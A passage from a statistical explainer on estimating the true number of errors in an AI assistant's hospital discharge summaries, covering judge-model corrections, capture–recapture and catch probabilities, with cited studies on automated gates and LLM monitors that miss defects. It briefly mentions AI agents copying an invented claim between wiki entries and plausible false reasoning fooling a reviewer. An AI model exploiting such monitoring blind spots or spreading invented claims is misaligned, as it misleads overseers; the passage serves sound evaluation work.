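error rate = flagged share of the log − (flags in the sample − errors in the sample) ÷ outputs in the sample

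Suppose the pharmacists read 3,000 random summaries and find three errors, while the reader flagged 17 of the same summaries. The excess is 14 in 3,000, or 0.467%. Subtracting it from 0.575% leaves 0.108%, or about 217 errors. But a sample this small could easily have contained five more false alarms, which would have made the estimate about −117.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the errors that people found and uses the reader only to adjust that result:

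error rate = errors in the sample ÷ outputs in the sample + λ × (flagged share of the log − flagged share of the sample)

The best value of the weight λ depends mainly on how closely the flags match real errors. At the hospital it is about 0.13, because most flags are false. The estimate is 202 errors with 17 flags in the sample and 159 with 22, so five extra false alarms no longer ruin the estimate.

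Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even the plain version has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the reader is perfect. The proof assumes that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the same data. Their formulas give the following variances for the hospital's figures, with 3,000 summaries read.

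| Method | Variance relative to counting errors in the sample |
|---|---|
| Counting errors, with no automated reader | 1 |
| PPI++ | about 0.9 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | about 5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | about 9 |

With two of these methods, the hospital would do better to ignore its automated reader. PPI++ reduces the variance by only about 10%. Reading all the flagged summaries and 4,000 unflagged ones reduces it by about two-thirds compared with reading the same number of summaries at random. When errors are this rare, the automated reader is far more useful for choosing which summaries people should read than for correcting a total afterwards.

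The two methods compare differently when the outcome is common. Chen and colleagues estimated how often Chatbot Arena users preferred one model to another, using people's votes for 10% of the comparisons and a model's judgments for the rest. The 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while those from Rogan–Gladen averaged 76 to 96 points, too wide to be of much use. Their simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, so they did not test rates near one error in 1,000.

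Rogan–Gladen works better when the calibration set has a different error rate from the log. Suppose the hospital borrows 1,000 labelled summaries from another hospital, and 200 of them are wrong because somebody collected them to study mistakes. The reader flags 150 of the wrong ones and four of the 800 correct ones. Plain prediction-powered inference assumes the set is representative of the log, so it adds 46 errors per 1,000 summaries to the reader's count and estimates about 10,350 errors in the log. Rogan–Gladen uses only the sensitivity and specificity from the set and still gives about 201.

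Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. It did so because Lee and colleagues assumed that the reader's sensitivity and specificity were the same in the calibration set as in the set being measured. That assumption might not hold for the borrowed summaries if the other hospital writes its orders differently. Even if it does hold, four false alarms in 800 leave the specificity far too uncertain to estimate an error rate of 0.1%.

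When people have labelled few outputs, another option is to rule out implausible values for the reader's performance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate together with the reader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, restricting the last two to ranges suggested by the labelled outputs. This adds some bias but makes the estimates vary less. The paper reports a mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value) up to about 9% lower than that of methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the reader's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative.

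The hospital would probably gain less. If its sample contains three errors and the reader flagged two of them, the method's default range for the reader's sensitivity is very wide, from about 35% to 84%.

### A gate that flagged nothing

Every correction that starts from flags fails if there are no flags. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns, using scenarios such as a cancelled order or a complicated diet. A language model judged each conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail check, the gate, decided whether it counted as a failure.

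The gate did not fail any of the 100 conversations in one batch. An analyst who read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch. The gate caught 0 of the 23, which by the rule of three puts its sensitivity below about 13%.

The language model may have noticed these defects, but it could mark a conversation down only for misunderstanding the customer's intent, for its brand voice or for poor personalisation. It wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125 conversations in a set of 220. A keyword search identified 114 of these notes as describing faults in the customer's cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The model had scored 113 of those 114 under "brand voice", the loosest of the three categories.

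None of the notes could have changed the gate's result, because the developers had connected the gate only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not to the quality scores. The 0 of 23 therefore reflects how the company had set up its checks, and is weak evidence of how well a language model can spot a bad order. The 125 notes don't show that the model spotted bad orders well either, because nobody checked every note against the conversation, and some may have been false alarms.

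The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot fix a result with no flags, because the numerator is then specificity − 1, which is zero at best and otherwise negative. If the gate never flags a real defect or a correct conversation, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so the denominator is also zero and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a gate cannot put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human data. That is right when the gate's sensitivity is unknown or could be zero. If people had separately shown that the gate catches 20% of defective conversations, then 100 conversations without a flag would rule out defect rates above about 15% (3 ÷ 100 ÷ 0.2).

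The "one in five" in the title comes from weaker evidence. In an overlapping batch, the company's automated checks detected two of nine recurring failure patterns, or 22% (interval 6% to 55%), and a pooled estimate across batches was about 18%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a gate with a sensitivity of about 20% could flag failures in 10% of conversations when the true share was 29% to 56%. They present this only as an illustration, because they had not measured specificity and their sensitivity estimate is based on patterns rather than single replies.

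The checks did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and worst on faults that required comparing several turns. This pattern probably applies more widely. In one test, a customer asked the price of a flat white, asked two questions about its strength, and then said to confirm the order. To judge the agent's response, a reader has to remember what it had offered three turns earlier.

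The exact figures are unlikely to carry over to other systems. They come from one agent serving one brand, and the generated conversations included more difficult, many-turn cases than ordinary customers would produce. A single analyst found the 23 defects. When two people separately labelled 80 other conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, including eight that both identified. Cohen's kappa was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a defect that the other caught, so the analyst's count of 23 may well be too low.

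A second language model may be a poorer check than a second person. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed criticisms that people and AI models had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Peer review is a different task from finding wrong doses, and some of the overlap may reflect the most prominent flaws in each paper.

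If AI readers also tend to overlook the same things, adding a second one would catch few more errors. Two readers that each miss 50 of the hospital's 200 errors would together miss only about 12 if their misses were independent, but all 50 if they missed the same ones. If the log includes a model's own reasoning, a plausible but false explanation of its answer can also lead an automated reader to accept an error.

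### Calibration borrowed from another model

New labels cost money, so a vendor that has measured its reader's sensitivity and specificity on one model will be tempted to reuse those figures for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this reuse on two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered multiple-choice questions with known answers. Larger models then read their reasoning, without the final answer, and judged whether it led to the correct choice.

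Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly, and Qwen answered 71.8% correctly. One of the judges, Mistral Large, wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. Fiedler calibrated the Rogan–Gladen correction on Qwen alone and applied it to both models. As a result, the correction counted nearly all of the rejected Gemma answers as real errors and put Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%. It made Gemma 3 appear 33 percentage points worse than Qwen, with an interval from 19 to 49 points, when Gemma 3 was about five points better.

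The uncorrected scores were also wrong, but by less, putting Gemma 3 about 13 points behind. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately on each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from Gemma 3 being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

Fiedler recommends checking an automated reader's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. A perfect reader has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0. Because the correction divides by J, a low value magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the outputs under study. When Mistral Large read biology answers, its J was 0.38 on Qwen's and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Both the low value and the gap between the two were clear warnings that the correction could be unreliable.

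A corrected estimate can still be unreliable when J is high or differs little between models. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be chance. The borrowed calibration still put Gemma 3 behind by about nine points with one judge and six with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. The hospital's reader has a J of 0.745, higher than any in Fiedler's tests, yet its corrected total is extremely fragile. This is because J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, while an estimate of how often a rare error occurs depends almost entirely on specificity.

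Investigators face the same problem whenever a system changes during the period they are studying. Suppose the hospital's vendor updates the assistant halfway through, and the new version writes doses in a format that doubles the reader's false alarm rate to 1%, while the assistant's own error rate stays at 0.1%. Using the old calibration, investigators would estimate 100 errors before the update and about 770 after it, and the hospital might blame the update for a rise that never happened. They could prevent this mistake by calibrating the reader separately for each version, and could detect it by reading the flagged summaries.

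Fiedler advises that published results give the sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and state which model's outputs the calibration used. If these figures look poor, investigators should make a weaker claim rather than search for the method that gives the most welcome answer.

### Calibrating on caught cases

Measuring the reader's sensitivity on the 41 wrong doses that hospital staff noticed and recorded would probably overestimate it. Pharmacists and nurses tend to notice obvious errors, such as a dose ten times too high, and these are also the easiest for the reader to find. Staff and the reader could both miss a dose of 40 mg instead of 30 mg.

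Suppose the reader flags 39 of the 41 caught cases, or 95%. It flags 150 of the 200 errors overall, so it flags only 111 of the 159 that nobody had caught, or 70%. An investigator who confirmed the 150 flagged errors and applied the 95% rate to all errors would estimate a total of 150 ÷ 0.95, or 158, and conclude that the reader had missed eight errors when it had missed 50.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is vulnerable to the same mistake, even though it tolerates a calibration set with a different error rate from the log's. Lee and colleagues assume that the reader recognises errors equally well in the calibration set and in the log, which does not hold if the calibration set is made up of unusually obvious errors. With a sensitivity of 95%, the correction gives about 159. Collecting more caught cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

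Caught cases are still useful for finding a bad reader. If the hospital's program had missed 20 of the 41, the investigators would know it needed work before they relied on it. They could also plant errors by changing the dose in correct summaries and count how many the reader flagged, but the result would depend on how subtle the changes were.

The random sample of unflagged summaries doesn't have this problem, because it includes obvious and subtle errors in the proportions in which the reader missed them. But it finds few errors. Finding one in 4,000 summaries doesn't establish that the reader missed exactly 50, but it does show that the estimate of eight, based on the caught cases, may be far too low.

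## How many errors went uncaught for each one caught

Although the 41 caught cases are a poor test of the automated reader, they can lead to an estimate of the total if investigators know how often staff catch an error. The number of caught cases should be close to the unknown total multiplied by the average catch probability. Turning this around gives:

estimated errors = caught cases ÷ catch probability

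At the hospital, the estimated total is 41 ÷ 0.205, or 200 errors, so about four went uncaught for each one caught. Even if the 20.5% catch rate were known exactly, the total would still have a range of about 145 to 255, because the number of errors staff catch varies by chance.

In practice the investigators don't know the catch probability, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

| Assumed catch probability | Estimated errors | Uncaught errors per caught case |
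|---|---|---|
| 5% | 820 | 19 |
| 20% | 205 | 4 |
| 50% | 82 | 1 |

The formula also requires every caught case to be a real error. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) allows for false reports when it estimates how much of language models' output is invented. It multiplies the number of tokens a detector marked as invented by the detector's precision, the share of its marks that are right. It then divides by the detector's recall, or sensitivity, which serves as the catch probability. At the hospital, an investigator can check each complaint against the patient's discharge order and discard the mistaken ones before dividing.

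### Measuring the catch probability

The hospital can measure the catch probability by planting known errors and counting how many staff report. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces this idea in software testing to a 1972 proposal by Mills. The hospital could plant 100 wrong doses in summaries for invented patients, so that no real patient receives one. If staff report 20 of them, the exact interval for the catch probability is about 13% to 29%, which puts the total between about 140 and 324 errors.

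Critics of Mills's method objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the hospital's planted doses were all ten times too high, staff might report 60 of the 100, and the estimate would fall to 68 errors. Planting also measures how alert staff are now. After a patient has come to harm, staff are probably reading summaries more carefully than they did during the 200 days.

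Investigators can avoid both problems by taking errors from a random sample of the log and checking which ones staff had already reported, but this takes a lot of reading. Suppose pharmacists spend about 1,300 hours reading 40,000 summaries and find 40 errors, eight of them already reported. The estimated catch probability is 20%, with an interval from 9% to 36%, so the total could be from about 115 to 450. Investigators can also estimate the total directly from the same sample, at 200 with a margin of about 31%, which is more precise than calculating it from the catch probability.

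A measured catch probability is more useful where the log no longer exists. The hospital's pharmacists read all the flagged summaries and a sample of the rest, and estimated that there were between about 151 and 427 errors in total. Staff had caught 41, so the catch probability was between about 10% and 27%. Suppose a second hospital used the same assistant, deleted its logs and has only 30 confirmed complaints. If its staff were equally likely to catch an error, it had between about 110 and 310 errors. This range is wide, but without the first hospital's log there would be no basis for an upper limit.

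### Two departments and their overlap

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of errors from the caught ones alone, using the overlap between two separate channels through which people report errors. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see what share is already marked. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) dates the method to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

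At the hospital, the pharmacists' 24 tickets act as the marks and the nurses' 19 reports as the second catch.

| | Nurses caught | Nurses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists caught | 2 | 22 |
| Pharmacists missed | 17 | unknown |

Suppose that a pharmacist's catching an error makes a nurse neither more nor less likely to catch it. The nurses should then catch the same share of the pharmacists' 24 errors as of all the errors. They caught 2 of the 24, so 2 ÷ 24 should be about equal to 19 ÷ total. Rearranging this gives the Lincoln–Petersen formula:

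estimated errors = (pharmacists' cases × nurses' cases) ÷ cases that both caught

The estimated total is 24 × 19 ÷ 2, or 228. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula by estimating the unknown cell, the number of cases neither department caught. If the departments work independently, that number should be 22 × 17 ÷ 2, or 187. Adding the 41 caught cases gives the same total of 228.

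A small overlap makes this formula unstable. One shared case fewer would double the estimate to 456, while one more would reduce it only to 152, so the formula tends to overestimate. With no shared cases, it would divide by zero. Chapman published a correction in 1951:

estimated errors = (pharmacists' cases + 1) × (nurses' cases + 1) ÷ (shared cases + 1) − 1

This gives 25 × 20 ÷ 3 − 1, or about 166 errors. The usual formula for the variance, with n₁ and n₂ as the two departments' counts and m as the overlap, is:

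variance = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

The standard error, the square root of the variance, is about 72. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 25 to 307, but the lower end is impossible because staff caught 41 errors. Calculating the range on a logarithmic scale for the uncaught errors alone, then adding the 41 caught, avoids this problem and gives a total of about 85 to 398.

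| Shared cases | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 499 |
| 1 | 456 | 249 |
| 2 | 228 | 166 |
| 3 | 152 | 124 |
| 4 | 114 | 99 |

Chance alone could easily produce any of these overlaps. If the hospital's 200 errors were all equally easy to catch and caught independently by each department, the departments would share 2.3 cases on average. The investigators can't choose between 100 errors and 500 with much confidence, because the estimate depends on whether two or three people happened to report the same summary.

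### Obvious and subtle errors

A larger problem is that some errors are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose half of the hospital's 200 errors are obvious, and pharmacists have a 22% chance of catching each one while nurses have a 17% chance. The other half are subtle, and each department has only a 2% chance of catching each one. The pharmacists would still catch 24 errors on average and the nurses 19, but the expected overlap would rise from 2.3 to 3.8.

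With an overlap of four, Chapman's estimate is 99 errors, half the true number. The estimate is low because 22 of the 24 errors the pharmacists caught are obvious ones. Nurses catch about 16% of these errors but only 9.5% of all errors, so the formula greatly overestimates the share of all errors that nurses catch.

The standard error also falls, from 72 to 32. The usual 95% range would be about 37 to 161, which looks more precise than the range from independent channels but excludes the true value. More data of the same kind would not remove the bias. In a much larger hospital with the same mixture of errors, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would settle at about 60% of the true total.

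Investigators could try to estimate the number of obvious and subtle errors separately. This works for the obvious errors but not for the subtle ones. Each department would catch only about two of the 100 subtle errors, and there is only about a 4% chance that at least one would appear in both sets. With no overlap, Chapman's formula gives an estimate of 3 × 3 ÷ 1 − 1, or eight subtle errors.

The investigators also cannot rule out the mixture from their own figures, because if half the errors were subtle, the departments would still have two or fewer cases in common about 27% of the time.

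Dependence can also make the estimate too high. When a pharmacist corrects a wrong dose before the patient goes home, no nurse can report it later. If that happened to half of the errors the pharmacists caught, the expected overlap would halve and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would nearly double. Specialisation also raises the estimate, for example if pharmacists mostly notice interactions with blood thinners while nurses mostly notice insulin doses. If pharmacists tell nurses what to look for, the estimate falls because the nurses then report the same errors.

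Researchers who estimate wildlife populations or software defects worry more often about underestimating than overestimating, because some animals and some defects are hard for anyone to find. When Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web in 1998, they treated their result as a lower bound for this reason. Before doing the same, the hospital's investigators would need to know whether the person who caught an error usually removed it from everyone else's view.

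### Tests against known defects

Briand and colleagues checked the method on documents whose defects they knew. Between 1994 and 1995, software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, each working alone, had read requirements documents (descriptions of what a program must do) for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Researchers had first put 15 to 29 defects found in earlier work back into each document. Six to eight people read each document, so Briand and colleagues could take every possible pair of readers, estimate the total number of defects from the overlap in what the two found, and compare the estimate with the true number.

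The median Lincoln–Petersen estimate from two readers was 45% too low. With three readers, a version of the same method was 34% too low. For 27 of the 139 possible pairs, the formula produced no estimate, presumably because the two readers had found nothing in common. Briand and colleagues had set a limit of 20% on the typical error and concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. Some methods that looked better on average occasionally failed badly, and the worst estimate from three readers was 15 times the true number.

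Multiplying by a fixed factor to correct a known bias can reduce the typical error but still give poor results for individual documents. If the total estimated from two readers is typically 45% too low, the factor is about 1.8. Briand and colleagues worked out the factor from all the documents but one and applied it to that one. The median error improved, but the variance tripled for two readers. Estimates that had been far too low stayed low, and those that had been about right became much too high. At the hospital, the same factor would raise the total from 166 errors to about 300.

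El-Emam and Laitenberger judged estimates by whether they led to the right decision about inspecting a document again, rather than by how accurate the totals were. They simulated inspections of a document with 30 defects under 48 combinations of reader skill and defect difficulty, 1,000 times each. Chapman's formula performed best for two readers. A wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. In one of their examples, readers found 20 of the 30 defects and the estimated total was 24. This put the share found at 83% instead of the true 67%, but both figures were above the 57% that the organisation required.

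The hospital's biased estimate of 99 errors would have the same limited use. Although it is only half the true number, it is enough to show that staff had missed more errors than they caught. It would be a poor basis for deciding how many patients to contact.

The results of these tests may not apply to a hospital log. The documents were short, and their readers were looking for defects, while nurses and pharmacists notice wrong doses in the course of other work. Walia and Carver (2008) argued in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that developers should not rely on these models until someone had evaluated them on naturally occurring defects. However, nobody knows the true total of such defects for certain.

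### Three or more channels

A third channel lets investigators partly check the independence assumption. Suppose the hospital also telephones patients after discharge and records the wrong doses they mention. For those errors, investigators can fill in all four cells of the earlier table, including the one for errors that both departments missed, and see whether pharmacists and nurses tend to catch the same ones. Fienberg extended capture–recapture to several lists in 1972 by treating them as a larger table with one missing cell. Estimating that cell still requires assuming that the pattern among errors patients reported also holds among those they didn't, which more data from the three channels can't confirm.

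With more channels, the number of errors caught only once also becomes informative. If most errors appear on a single list, many others probably appear on none. A simple formula by Chao uses this:

estimated errors = distinct errors caught + (errors caught once)² ÷ (2 × errors caught twice)

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) works through an example in which six batches of reports from volunteer software testers contained 12 distinct bugs. Seven bugs appeared in only one batch each, and two appeared in exactly two. Chao's simple formula gives 12 + 49 ÷ 4, or about 24 bugs. The paper's more elaborate version, which also allows for differences between testers, gives 24.

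Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, an estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find, for groups of four or more experienced readers. It should not be used with two channels. With two, its simplest form adds half of the errors caught only once to the total caught, so the hospital's estimate would be 41 + 39 ÷ 2, or about 60. Because it can never add more than half the total caught, the estimate would not reveal a low catch probability even if staff had missed thousands of errors.

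Errors caught only once can also be used to estimate the chance that the next error caught will be of a new kind. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) divides the number of bugs seen exactly once by the number of times users met any bug. In simulations with 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate was never below the true chance. If six of the hospital's 41 caught cases were each the only one of their kind, such as a confusion between two insulin brands, the estimated chance that the next caught case would be of a new kind would be 6 ÷ 41, or about 15%. This estimate covers only the kinds of error that staff can notice.

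### Automated readers as channels

Recent evidence suggests that investigators without two departments can't rely on the overlap between two language models' findings from the log, because the models find too many of the same errors. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had AI agents search 20 open-source software projects for bugs. They compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months.

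One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, searched the projects ten times and reported 2,774 bugs per run on average. About 57% of one run's findings turned up in another run. If two runs were the two channels, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 2,774 ÷ 0.57, or about 4,900 bugs. But a run found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. With the maintainers as the other channel, the estimate becomes 2,774 ÷ 0.076, or about 36,500. (Paina and colleagues did not calculate these totals, and both include some false findings.)

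The two totals differ more than sevenfold because neither pair of channels is independent, and the resulting errors run in opposite directions. Repeated runs of one model find and miss the same bugs, so 4,900 is probably far too low. Agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while a missing branch for a supported kind of input made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. The two groups therefore overlap less than independent channels would, so 36,500 is probably too high.

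Using a different model for the second search would not solve the problem. Other models found 87% of the maintainers' bugs that Luna found in all nine of the runs compared, and 5% of those it never found. If bugs were equally easy to find within each type, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%.

A large overlap can make such an estimate look precise. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) ran two automated classifiers over 2,000 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A keyword search flagged 49 markets, a search by meaning flagged 56, and both flagged 30 of the same markets. Chapman's formula gives about 91 relevant markets, with a 95% range of 78 to 104. That range accounts only for chance variation. The paper warns that the total will be biased downward if the classifiers tend to flag the same markets, and it uses the result only as a diagnostic.

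Chapman's formula also adds no information when one channel catches nothing, because it then always returns the other channel's count. In *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with AI tools, Claude built a piece of work and ChatGPT audited it. ChatGPT reported 12 problems and Claude had noticed none of them, so the formula gives 1 × 13 ÷ 1 − 1 = 12. If Claude had noticed one problem outside those 12, the estimate would have been 25.

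The same kind of reasoning can be more reliable when a random label does the marking. In May and June 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of entries on a public German wiki for software developers, using 3,103 user names. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, wanted to know how many separate runs were behind them. The test environment had given each run an invented calendar date, and many agents put it in their names. Two runs with the same date leave only one distinct date, so repeats reveal how many runs there were:

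distinct dates = 365 × [1 − (1 − 1 ÷ 365)^(number of runs)]

Lütje counted 332 distinct dates after removing names that appeared to contain real dates. Solving the formula gives about 876 runs, with a 95% interval from 774 to 995. The estimate assumes that the environment chose all dates with equal probability. If some dates were more common, the true number would be higher. Other ways of reconstructing the runs gave totals from about 800 to 1,400, a wider range than the interval.

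### When vigilance changes

The catch probability can change over 200 days. Suppose hospital staff caught 30 of the first 100 errors, then tired of filing tickets that someone always closed as one-offs, and caught only 11 of the next 100. An investigator who measured the catch probability at the end would get 11% and estimate 41 ÷ 0.11, or 373 errors. Measuring it at the beginning would give 30% and an estimate of 137. Dividing each period's caught errors by that period's catch probability gives the correct total, 30 ÷ 0.30 + 11 ÷ 0.11, or 200.

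Shared changes in vigilance also lower capture–recapture estimates. If pharmacists and nurses were both three times as likely to catch an error in the first half as in the second, the expected overlap would rise from 2.3 cases to 2.9, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would fall to about 160, even if every error were equally easy to spot. Investigators can reduce this bias by estimating each period separately, but two shared cases are too few for reliable separate estimates.

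The number of errors an automated reader reports can depend on its instructions. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gave models short texts containing grammatical errors and sometimes told them how many to expect. In one text with four errors, GPT-4o reported one when given no number and six when the prompt suggested six. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in another text with four, but only two when the prompt suggested two. These are selected examples, and models did not always match the suggested number. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, reported two errors when the prompt suggested five. Still, if a hospital told its reader about the 41 caught cases halfway through a search, the catch probability could change even though the program stayed the same.

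### Duplicate reports

Before calculating anything, investigators have to work out which reports concern the same error. Duplicate reports within one department inflate the estimate. If the pharmacists had filed 30 tickets about their 24 errors and nobody had noticed the duplicates, Chapman's estimate would rise from 166 to about 206. Mistakes in matching reports between departments distort it more. Missing one of the two shared cases raises the estimate to 249, while wrongly matching two different patients' methotrexate errors lowers it to 124.

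A summary's identification number settles most of these cases. Without one, people have to compare descriptions. In a study by Briand and colleagues, readers located the same defect in different parts of a document, so two people had to merge the lists before anyone could count the overlap. Paina and colleagues used a language model for this and tested it on 67 matches that experts had confirmed. It found 65 or 66 of them in each of five trials and added at most one false match. The hospital has only two matches, though, so even one mistake would change the estimate considerably.

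Reports under different names may also have a single origin. On one page of the German wiki, Lütje found the same sentence 16 times, under 11 names. The sentence was about the arrival of a sixth round of questions, which had never happened. Agents had copied the sentence from one another. Likewise, if eleven nurses repeat something they heard at a shift handover, their accounts count as one report.

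If the hospital had kept only each department's totals, nobody could calculate the overlap. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a method for cases where the overlap is unknown, but it requires each inspector's separate counts for several items, not just two grand totals.

### Patients whom neither department sees

Every formula here assumes that someone could have caught each error. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists and nurses check summaries only for patients who return to its own clinics, and half of the 200 errors concern patients who go elsewhere. The pharmacists could still catch 24 errors and the nurses 19, all among the 100 they might have seen. If the two groups caught errors independently, the expected overlap would be 4.6 and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be about 100. That estimate would be right for the returning patients but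 would omit the 100 errors concerning patients who went elsewhere.

The opposite happens if each department sees different patients. If pharmacists deal only with surgical patients and nurses only with medical ones, they can never report the same error. Chapman's formula would then give 499 whether the true total was 50 or 5,000.

More staff reports don't help if they all come from the same clinics. The hospital would need to call some of the patients who went elsewhere, or randomly sample summaries from the log, where those patients' errors are as likely to appear as anyone else's.

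## Whether the caught cases were warning enough

The hospital's investigators can look at all 41 caught cases together, but the pharmacist who closed the first ticket had only one. Before blaming anyone for missing a warning, the investigators have to work out what a careful person should have concluded from one or two wrong doses. Hindsight makes early signs look clearer than they were, so it is safer to calculate this from what staff knew then.

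### What one caught case is worth

Suppose the first ticket arrives within the first 5,000 summaries, which is five days' work, and staff catch 20% of errors. Each possible error rate would lead them to expect a different number of tickets by then:

expected caught cases = summaries × error rate × catch probability

| Error rate | Expected caught cases | Chance of exactly one | How far one case favours 1 in 1,000 |
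|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 4.8% | about 8 to 1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% | about 370 to 1 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds. A single ticket is strong evidence against an error rate of 1 in 1,000,000. It does much less to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 20,000, although the higher rate would produce 200 errors over 200 days and the lower one ten.

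For any two rates, the ratio is:

likelihood ratio = (higher rate ÷ lower rate)^(caught cases) × e^−(difference in expected caught cases)

One case gives a ratio of 20 × e^−0.95, or about 8. If a second case has appeared by the 10,000th summary, the ratio rises to 20² × e^−1.9, or about 60.

Suppose a manager initially thinks an error rate of 1 in 20,000 is ten times as likely as one of 1 in 1,000. She should give the higher rate a 44% chance after one ticket and an 86% chance after two. But if she closes the first ticket as a one-off and ignores it when judging the second, she returns to her original odds and arrives at 44% again. She could do this 41 times, and each decision would look reasonable by itself.

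Keeping separate records has a similar effect. After 10,000 summaries, the pharmacists and the nurses would each have caught about one error. The pharmacists' case favours the higher rate by about 6 to 1, and the nurses' case favours it by about 8 to 1. If the two departments catch errors independently and the errors are different, the two cases together favour the higher rate by about 50 to 1, but neither department could know that without seeing the other's list.

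A single caught case is more alarming when staff catch few errors. If they catch only 5% of errors, catching one in 5,000 summaries is about 16 times as likely at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 20,000. If they catch half, it is only about twice as likely, because at the higher rate they should have caught two or three errors by then.

### Reasons to discount the warning

Anyone who watches many systems will often see caught cases, even if nearly all the systems are sound. Suppose a vendor supplies 1,000 hospitals. In 990 of them the assistant's error rate is 1 in 20,000, and in the other ten it is 1 in 1,000. After 5,000 summaries at each hospital, about 48 of the 990 and about six of the ten will have at least one caught case. If the vendor took any caught case as proof of a high error rate, it would be wrong about nearly nine in ten of these hospitals.

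This doesn't change the likelihood ratio, but it limits what one ticket can justify. It is reasonable to check before withdrawing the assistant. A random sample of 3,000 summaries has a 95% chance of containing an error if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and a 14% chance if it is 1 in 20,000. The vendor could also wait to see whether a second ticket arrives by 10,000 summaries, which would leave about five false alarms and six real ones, but the faulty assistants would keep making errors in the meantime.

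A sceptic could also object that the investigators chose the rival rates afterwards. A rate of 1 in 1,000 makes one caught case in 5,000 summaries most likely, so the comparison favours it. The investigators can reduce this advantage by giving equal weight to rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which makes the average chance of exactly one case about 15%. One case then favours this mixture over 1 in 20,000 by about 3 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, and two cases favour it by about 21 to 1 instead of 60 to 1. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single case, but it is weaker after the second.

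Staff may instead take a caught case as a sign that their checks work, and they could be right. An error rate of 1 in 5,000 with every error caught produces the same expected number of tickets as a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 20% caught, but in the second scenario four errors get through for each one caught. Collecting more tickets cannot show which scenario is real, because the expected number depends only on the error rate multiplied by the catch probability. To find out, the hospital has to measure the catch probability, for example by planting errors.

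### The harm to expect

The hospital can also calculate how likely the uncaught errors were to harm someone. Suppose staff correct the 41 caught doses in time, and each of the 159 uncaught errors has an independent 0.5% chance of harming a patient. The chance of at least one harm within the 200 days is then 1 − 0.995^159, or 55%. This result depends heavily on the 0.5%, which the hospital would have to estimate from the drugs and doses involved. With a 0.1% chance per error, the result falls to 15%, and with 2% it rises to 96%.

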